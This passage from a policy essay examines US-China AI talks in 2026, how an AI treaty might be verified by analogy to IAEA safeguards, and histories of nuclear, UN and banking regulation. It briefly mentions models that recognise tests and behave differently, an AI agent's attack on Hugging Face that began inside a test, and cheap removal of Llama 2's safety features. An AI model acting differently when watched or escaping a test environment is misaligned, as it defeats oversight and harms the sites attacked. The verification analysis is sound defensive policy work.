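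At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which the table compares.

| | United States, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
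| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The statements are nearly identical apart from the name, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording. This is an improvement on May, when both governments announced "strategic stability" but, as Liu argued in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, meant different things by it. Neither statement limits what a company may build.

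Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods would be useful, but it would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed.

The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but it depends on companies as well as governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has no such federal law. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggested any case in which an AI agent breaks into websites in either country, which would cover the attack on Hugging Face.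 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that test.

As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel might also fail when it was most needed. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials from the two countries met in early November 2026 to discuss more reliable ways of communicating in a crisis.

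### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

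TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments would have to define "major operation" and decide whether an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered much less, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would go further if Beijing confirmed it in similar terms.

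The new American chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had already said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. The leaders made a promise about military AI that requires little of them for now, while the dispute over who gets the best chips worsened.

### Signs that an agreement is near

A working incident channel is the easiest next step. The two governments would show they were serious if they named staff to run it and published a threshold for using it. It would be better evidence if one government sent a warning and the other acted on it. A US law requiring companies to report incidents would also help, even if Congress passed it for domestic reasons.

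An agreement aimed at third parties would most closely resemble the NPT. The United States and China could publish the same list of capabilities that no company should release, and ask other countries to adopt it in return for access to models and chips. It would be a good sign if the United States offered to relax a chip restriction as part of such a deal, or if a Chinese company withheld a model because of it.

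Limits on the two countries' own frontier models still look remote. They would seem closer if American officials said publicly how much of their lead they would give up and what they wanted in return, or if both governments proposed steps to take at the same time. A demand that China reveal its data centres before the United States gave up anything would repeat Baruch's mistake. Cancelled sessions of the dialogue, or Chinese countermeasures over chips that also closed the incident channel, would suggest that even the modest agreements of 2026 were in trouble. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there.

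## Can AI be inspected as nuclear material is?

If the United States and China agreed to limit their frontier models, each would want to check that the other was complying. IAEA inspectors can do this for nuclear material because it is a physical substance and they know roughly how much of it makes a bomb. AI inspectors would have several things to look for, and the easiest to count are not the most dangerous.

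### Uranium beside chips, weights and algorithms

Developers train a model by using thousands of chips for weeks or months to run an algorithm that learns from data. This produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Bomb-grade material is scarce | One company makes most of the advanced ones | Few companies can produce the best, but some publish theirs | Many are public |
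| Detectability | Radiation, and particles from enrichment plants | Large clusters need big buildings, power and cooling | Very low, since they are a computer file | Very low |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes |
| Does the quantity indicate danger? | Yes, about 8 kg of plutonium might make a bomb | Roughly, since more chips can train a more capable model | Hardly, since the size of the file says little | No useful quantity exists |

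*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many proposals focus on chips and data centres. It compares computing power with data, algorithms and skilled staff, and finds that only computing power scores highly on all four of its criteria, because it is easy to detect, withhold and measure, and comes from few suppliers. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, which would help inspectors detect it. Inspectors could also ignore nearly all other computers, since chips for AI data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

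But a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, because it does the processing. Inspectors who count chips are counting equipment, whereas the IAEA also tracks what the equipment produces. That would be much harder for AI. An inventory can reveal diverted plutonium because the stock shrinks, but it would not reveal that someone had stolen a model's weights by copying them, because the original would still be there.

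Published model weights have no good nuclear parallel either. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one. But someone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without the expense of training it.

Tracking chips also leaves inspectors with limited knowledge of what the owners are doing with them. Satellite images can show most large data centres, though some may be underground or inside other industrial sites. Finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and changing a model can take even fewer. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public.

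### Accounting for compute

An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can estimate how much computing it could have done:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and utilisation is 40 per cent. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

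100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the company's declared work accounts for only 99 per cent of this, about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations are missing. How much that matters depends on what the inspectors are looking for. The gap is less than a sixth of the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but 31 times the 10²³ at which the American executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained on biological data.

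Nuclear inspectors have to work with gaps of this kind. At the large plutonium plant in the earlier example, a 1 per cent error amounted to about ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Gaps at real plants have also been large. In 2003 Japan said it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium, about 3 per cent of what its Tokai plant had separated since 1977. It later revised the figure down to 59 kg.

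A 1 per cent gap in a single 90-day run therefore looks less worrying than the same gap at a large plutonium plant. That will change if training runs keep growing. Belfield cites a projection that a single run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and 1 per cent of that would be enough to train GPT-4 a hundred times.

An error of only 1 per cent is also optimistic. Inspectors can count chips accurately, but utilisation depends on how well engineers have written the software. If the company declared 40 per cent utilisation and achieved 44, it would have 3.1 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations, more than it took to train GPT-4.

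### A threshold that moves

The IAEA has used the figure of 8 kg of plutonium since the 1970s. Skilled designers can build a bomb with less, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, but the critical mass of a given piece of plutonium depends on its physical properties and does not fall from year to year.

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers find better algorithms. Suppose it halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵, or about 3.1 × 10²⁴, in five years. This is the amount missing in the example above, so a gap that inspectors could once dismiss as measurement error would be enough to train a model that the original threshold was meant to cover.

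*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the threshold regularly, using broad tests of ability and adjusting the limit when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. This would work for a while, but each time the threshold was lowered, it would cover more data centres. Sastry and colleagues note that developers will keep using the savings to build more capable models, so the frontier should stay expensive. Counting chips is therefore better for watching the few companies at the frontier than for stopping an ability from spreading once it exists.

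### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that governments could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear arms control has already handled. He considered only the training of models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and only one verification method, in which the chips would help inspectors, for instance by keeping a log that shows any tampering.

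Baker listed the objections that governments had raised in nuclear negotiations and picked out those he thought would matter most for AI: secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents. For each, he looked for a nuclear agreement that had worked despite a similar or greater difficulty.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up some secrecy by telling each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range weapons, inspectors from each country counted the warheads on the other's missiles through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker's rough calculations put the cost of inspecting AI data centres at or below what states already accept for inspecting nuclear energy. He also found that every one of the strongest nuclear inspection systems had grown out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, accepted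 inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

His conclusion depends on two conditions. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways of checking chips that did not expose the owners' secrets or make the chips easier to attack. Governments would also have to set up an early, incomplete inspection system whose powers could be expanded once there was the political will.

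Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the engineering condition. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for inspecting software. His argument is therefore good evidence that governments might accept AI inspections if the technology worked, but not that the technology will work. He also draws his solutions from different treaties, whereas a single AI treaty might face all the difficulties at once.

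Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent than nuclear material, but in one way a closer one, because people can grow more of a germ from a small sample, much as they can copy a file. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the convention until defectors revealed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI companies would object for the same reason.

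### Tools that exist and tools that are still prototypes

Baker later led a more detailed study for RAND, an American research organisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six ways of doing this. Three rely on technology, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

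| Tool | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Number of chips, signs of tampering | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Nearly ready, but depends on staff being willing to talk |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs the chips ran | Some are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
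| Taps on network cables | Data moving between chips or out of the building | Mostly designs |
| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training a model or doing something else | Laboratory measurements |
| Repeating part of a computation | Whether declared training really took place | Research systems |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical tools until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem is how to work out the highest utilisation a given cluster could achieve, which is the weak point in the calculation above.

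Researchers are working on several of the technical tools. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a November 2026 paper, uses recordings of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use by customers and work unrelated to AI. Some of the training was hidden in periods declared as ordinary use, as a real cheat might do. Inspectors would need the method to work across tens of thousands of chips, against an operator who knew about the sensors.

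*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking a company's AI training after it has finished. The company stores intermediate results and commits to a digital fingerprint of each, so that it cannot change them later. A checker then picks small blocks of the calculation, repeats them inside a protected area of a processor, and compares the answers. This suits a customer who wants to know whether a supplier did the work, but rival governments may not trust the same processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device intended to avoid that problem, which would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, but offers only a schematic design.

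Belfield describes a simpler idea, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not answer in time, and the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use.

Visits by inspectors are the most dependable tool for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, although inspectors cannot watch a site continuously. It also cites an earlier judgement that the strictest level of auditing, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Much of the difficulty then becomes political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their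 most valuable buildings.

### Inspecting how a company behaves

Bank examiners check capital, but they also read internal records and question managers. An AI examiner could do the same to find out which tests a company ran before its own staff started using a model, who could stop a training run, whether anyone ignored a warning, and how well engineers isolated the computers on which they tested agents. An inspector could not learn any of this by counting chips. Isolation matters because the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test.

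Some standards for such an examination already exist. Belfield suggests that companies submit a safety case before a large training run, as the operators of nuclear power stations do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. He also cites a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing them. An examiner could check a company's claims against this scale without knowing how dangerous its models were.

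Inspecting a company's conduct can miss a dangerous model, because good procedures can still produce one. Examiners also need legal powers over the company, and a foreign government would not have them. Inspecting conduct therefore suits national regulators better than a treaty between rivals, unless each country agreed to let the other review its regulator's work.

### What tests of a model can establish

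Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, which is closer to what governments want to know than chip counts are. Testers who get a model to break into a well-defended computer have shown that it is capable of doing so.

A failed attempt proves much less, because other testers might succeed with better instructions, more tools or further training. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss those nobody has thought of, so they would use evaluations to adjust a compute limit but not to replace it.

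Even if a model never deceived its testers, they would need many trials to show that it rarely misbehaves. Suppose they run 300 independent trials and it never misbehaves. A model that misbehaved 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 about once in twenty attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. If customers used the model a million times a day, it could still misbehave on nearly 10,000 of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials. These estimates hold only if the trials resemble real use.

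*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can independently confirm a physical measurement. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to determine how a model works directly from its weights, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as conclusive.

Testers also need proof that the model they examined is the one the company uses. The technical tools could help by comparing the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the weights running in the data centre. Baker and colleagues also point out that inspectors who can confirm that a company followed a rule may still not know whether the rule makes anyone safer.

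### A joint test of the inspectors

In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests but had never ratified it, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The treaty took effect in 1990. Sastry and colleagues suggest the experiment as a model for trying out compute checks.

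A trial of AI inspections could take place in two working data centres, one American and one Chinese. In some weeks the operators would do only what they had declared. In others, a team with the resources of a government would try to hide a training run a tenth the size of the agreed limit. Inspectors from the other country would not know which weeks included such an attempt. A separate team would try to steal model weights through the inspectors' equipment, because neither government would accept devices that leaked secrets.

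If the inspectors found 59 out of 59 hidden runs, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they would catch at least 95 per cent of similar attempts. If they also raised few false alarms in the weeks without a hidden run, the result would largely settle whether inspectors can check declared data centres, the main technical doubt about Baker's argument. Testing whether they could find a secret data centre would require a separate exercise, in which one country hid a working cluster somewhere on its territory and invited the other to look for it.

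Trust could be an obstacle even to a trial. According to Hatz, Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. The two countries might therefore begin with simple power meters and chip counts. If the hiding team usually won, governments would know they needed permanent on-site inspectors or a limit on how many chips a country could own.

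## How well the institutions worked, and how long they held

A trial between cooperating governments cannot show how well inspections work when a country decides to cheat. The IAEA has faced cheating several times since 1991, and its most embarrassing failure led to the largest expansion of its powers.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on the nuclear material it declared. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel and found nothing missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up any work on nuclear weapons and let the IAEA search the whole country. The agency's teams discovered that Iraqi scientists had been enriching uranium and designing a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered. At another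 site that June, guards fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

The records at Tuwaitha had been correct. Safeguards at the time mainly checked whether declared material was still in place, and Iraq had built its programme mostly around undeclared material and machines. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power at an undeclared site. An AI agency that counted chips only in declared data centres would likewise miss chips in undeclared ones.

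In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts, and nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can take samples elsewhere to look for traces of secret work. If the evidence is good enough, the agency can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can vouch only for the material the country declared.

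More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Brazil and Egypt have long declined it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified it.

### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The composition of samples taken by inspectors showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors asked to see two waste sites, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision during talks with the United States, which led to a freeze on its nuclear programme in 1994. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council the next month,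 but the Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, which helped bring Iran to accept limits and closer inspection in a 2015 deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying with the limits. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that expecting steady compliance with any such agreement is unrealistic, because compliance depends on what the major powers want at the time.

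On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published what it said was the text of an IAEA report. A second war began in February 2026.

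The IAEA's Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China had voted to report Iran in 2006 but voted against it in 2026. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association judged that the Council was unlikely to act.

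The IAEA estimates that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it had reached that level, it would have contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as a significant quantity. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. In a report of 13 November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is not a finding that Iran was making a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

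Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The Russian magazine Profile (2026) reported that members of Iran's parliament have also registered bills to leave the NPT. Whether or not the attackers used anything inspectors had learned, other governments may now ask if declaring a plant makes it a target. Governments with large data centres could have the same worry about declaring them.

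The table lists the main cases that the Board has reported to the Security Council.

| Country and year of report | How the violation came to light | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Searches after a war | Demanded full disclosure |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA samples | Asked it to stay in the NPT |
| North Korea, 2003 | It expelled the inspectors | Nothing until the 2006 test |
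| Libya, 2004 | Libya admitted it after talks with Britain and the United States | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Iran, 2006 | An exile group | Sanctions |
| Syria, 2011 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 | Nothing |
| Iran, 2026 | IAEA samples, then refused access | A debate in October |

Routine inspections of declared material uncovered few of these violations. The agency did much better once it knew where to look, because its samples could expose a false account of what had happened there. This is a reason to value the whistleblowers and spies on Baker's list of tools for checking AI, since they can direct inspectors to the right places.

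### Who deserves credit for the small number of nuclear powers

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, up from three when the IAEA began work. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so North Korea is the only country that joined it without nuclear weapons and then built them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its account of what it had made.

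It is hard to say how much of this the agency achieved. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to abandon work that could have led to a bomb. Supplier countries restricted exports, and many governments never wanted nuclear weapons. Fear of detection probably discouraged some others, but a government that decides not to cheat rarely leaves a record of why. Governments with nothing to hide also had the least reason to refuse inspectors, so cheating would be rare among inspected countries even if inspections deterred nobody.

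The agency's value is easier to see where it settled a question of fact. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. This did not stop the United States and its allies from invading less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually confirmed that the inspectors had been right and that the programme had ended in 1991.

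Most of the agency's work attracts no such attention. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities and reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Old cases can also improve. In September 2026 its current head, Rafael Grossi, cited progress in checking Syria's compliance as an example of a problem returning to normal (Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026)).

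### The record of the veto

The Soviet Union cast the first veto in February 1946. The Soviet Union and later Russia have since cast more than 120. The United States cast its first in 1970 and has now cast more than 80. Britain and France have not cast one since 1989.

These totals are a poor measure of how often the veto prevented action. Many early Soviet vetoes blocked new members, sometimes the same country several times. But diplomats often drop a proposal when they know a permanent member will oppose it, and the totals don't include those cases.

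| Crisis | What the Council did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Recommended military help for South Korea | The Soviet delegate was boycotting meetings |
| Hungary, 1956 | No action against the Soviet invasion | Soviet veto |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Trade embargo in four days, authority to use force in four months | No permanent member protected Iraq |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Cut its peacekeeping force to 270 during a genocide | No government wanted to send troops |
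| Ukraine, 2022 | No action against the Russian invasion | Russian veto |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Failed to adopt several ceasefire resolutions | American vetoes |

The Security Council can fail even when no member casts a veto. While Rwandan militias and soldiers killed about 800,000 people, the Council's members had the legal power to send more troops, but they chose to withdraw most of the UN troops already in Rwanda.

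Syria shows how much depends on agreement between the major powers. In 2013, after the United States and Russia made a deal, the Security Council required Syria to destroy its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose founders modelled it on the IAEA, supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. It later found that Syria had broken the ban on chemical weapons, and in 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights. Wasil notes that stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria.

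Governments have found ways to work around the veto without removing it. When Britain and France blocked action over their attack on Egypt in 1956, the General Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, something the Charter does not mention. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Assembly decided in April 2022 to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Other governments can then say what they think of the decision, but the veto still blocks the Council.

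### The absence of a third world war

The UN's founders wanted above all to prevent another world war. The great powers have not fought one since 1945, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. The UN deserves some of the credit, because it gave rivals a place to negotiate and its peacekeepers separated armies in several smaller conflicts that could have spread.

Nuclear weapons are the most common rival explanation, since a war between nuclear powers could destroy both. Scholars also point to American military dominance, trade and the memory of two world wars. All of these were present for most of the period, so their effects are hard to separate.

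The long peace since 1945 may also be less unusual than people think. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Long gaps between very large wars were common enough in his model that the current peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly departed from the earlier pattern. Eighty years is therefore too short a period to prove that anything changed in 1945, though something may have. It would be just as hard to show that an AI agency had prevented a rare catastrophe.

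### The quiet decades in banking

The financial reforms of the 1930s seem to have a better record. Bank runs almost disappeared in the United States, and in most years between the Second World War and the mid-1970s fewer than ten banks failed. Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, writes in *Regulatory Cycles* (2018) that the country had no financial crisis until the mid-1980s despite growing quickly. He adds that one might take this as evidence that the rules benefited the whole economy, not just the small banks that had lobbied for some of them.

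But other countries had the same quiet period with different laws. In a 2001 study of 21 countries, Michael Bordo and colleagues found almost no banking crises between 1945 and 1971. Most governments at the time restricted the movement of money across borders, and banks held large amounts of safe government debt left over from the war. Many governments also capped interest rates, which discouraged banks from competing for deposits by taking risks. American deposit insurance probably explains why runs became rare in the United States, but not why banks were also stable in countries without it.

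The rules that had kept American banking stable also capped the interest on savings accounts, so when inflation rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money elsewhere. Congress responded by phasing out the caps in 1980, and in 1982 it let savings and loan associations, which mainly financed homes, make riskier loans. More than 1,000 of these associations failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124bn.

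The separation of deposit banking from securities dealing weakened well before Congress repealed most of it in 1999. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' sister companies earn a small share of their revenue from securities, and it raised the limit in steps to 25 per cent in 1996. The old law would not have stopped Lehman Brothers, which did not depend on ordinary deposits, from buying bad mortgages, though critics often blame the repeal for the crisis of 2008.

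### From Dodd-Frank to Silicon Valley Bank

Support for the 2010 rules faded faster. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision under the Dodd-Frank Act from $50bn to $250bn. The Senate approved the change 67 to 31, with support from both parties, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed its rules for banks below the new threshold.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from about $71bn at the end of 2019 to more than $200bn three years later. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8bn on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42bn the next day and tried to withdraw another $100bn the day after, when regulators closed the bank. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, but the government guaranteed all of them to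 stop the panic from spreading.

In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also supervisors who had been too slow to act. It said the changes since 2018 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It also calculated that under the older liquidity rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. The older rules might therefore have forced the bank to act earlier, but they might not have saved it, because that year's stress tests assumed a recession with falling interest rates.

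In July 2023, American regulators proposed to complete Basel III by raising the capital requirements of large banks. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the increase for the largest banks from 19 to 9 per cent. At the start of 2026, eight years after the Basel Committee agreed the last part of the standard, the United States had not adopted a final rule. The European Union applied most of the standard but had postponed the rules for trading until January 2027, when Britain also planned to start.

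### Dagher's ten crises

Dagher tested whether this loosening and tightening is a regular pattern. He started with a well-known list of the ten largest financial bubbles, dropped a debt crisis and two early episodes, added the British crash of 1825, and treated some recent booms separately. His ten cases are the British crashes of 1720 and 1825, the American crashes of 1929, the early 2000s and 2008, and crises in Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Ireland and Spain. For each, he used existing histories to judge whether laws and supervision loosened during the boom and tightened after the crash.

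Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720 at the request of the South Sea Company, which wanted to suppress rivals competing for investors' money. The Act restricted the formation of new companies, and Parliament kept it for a century after the crash. It repealed the Act in June 1825, near the height of the next boom, when many members sat on the boards of new companies. Panic followed within months, and close to 10 per cent of English banks had failed by the end of 1826.

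Sweden fits the pattern least well. It lifted old restrictions on its banks in the 1980s, but supervision did not decay and corruption stayed low. The reforms after its crisis were also milder.

Supervision can weaken while the law stays the same. Staff numbers at American financial regulators fell from the early 1990s until the mid-2000s, when lending was booming. Adjusted for inflation, the SEC's budget stopped growing during the stock market boom of the late 1990s and rose sharply after the crash. In Ireland, however, spending on supervisory staff rose during the boom while the government openly favoured light-touch regulation, so budgets alone do not show how strict supervisors are.

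Because all ten booms in the study ended in a crash, Dagher cannot show how often governments loosened rules without causing a crisis. He also relied on other historians' judgements, and he was careful not to say that stricter rules are always better. His evidence shows that rules often weaken when risks are building up, but not how much the weakening contributed to each crash.

*Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) suggests one reason politicians behave this way. In this later model, competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters they are competent, even though this makes policy worse overall.

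### Whether laws made in a crisis are bad laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks tightening regulation after a crisis is often a mistake. She argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that legislators have to be seen doing something before anyone knows what caused the crisis, so they adopt proposals that advocates had prepared for other problems. The resulting law is likely to contain errors, and the American system of checks and balances makes them hard to correct.

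Romano's main examples are Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at large companies. Research available at the time gave little support to several of Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on how companies govern themselves, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one costly audit. Dodd-Frank ordered regulators to write 400 rules, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. She does not think experts would necessarily do better. The Basel Committee, for example, let banks use their own risk ratings before 2008, and those ratings failed badly.

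In Kingdon's theory, ready-made proposals make reform possible, while Romano sees them as a reason to expect bad reform. Deposit insurance is a strong counterexample to her view, because the idea was decades old when it was adopted and still worked. Old proposals can be good, especially if people have spent the intervening years arguing about them.

Romano recommends that crisis laws expire unless legislators renew them after a review, and that regulators have the power to grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that serious financial reform can usually pass only after a crash. Banks are few, rich and permanently organised, while the investors and taxpayers who would benefit from stricter rules are numerous and pay little attention. A crash briefly gives advocates for investors and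 taxpayers the advantage. Coffee expects regulation to weaken once public anger subsides, which is when an expiry date would let the industry reopen the whole law.

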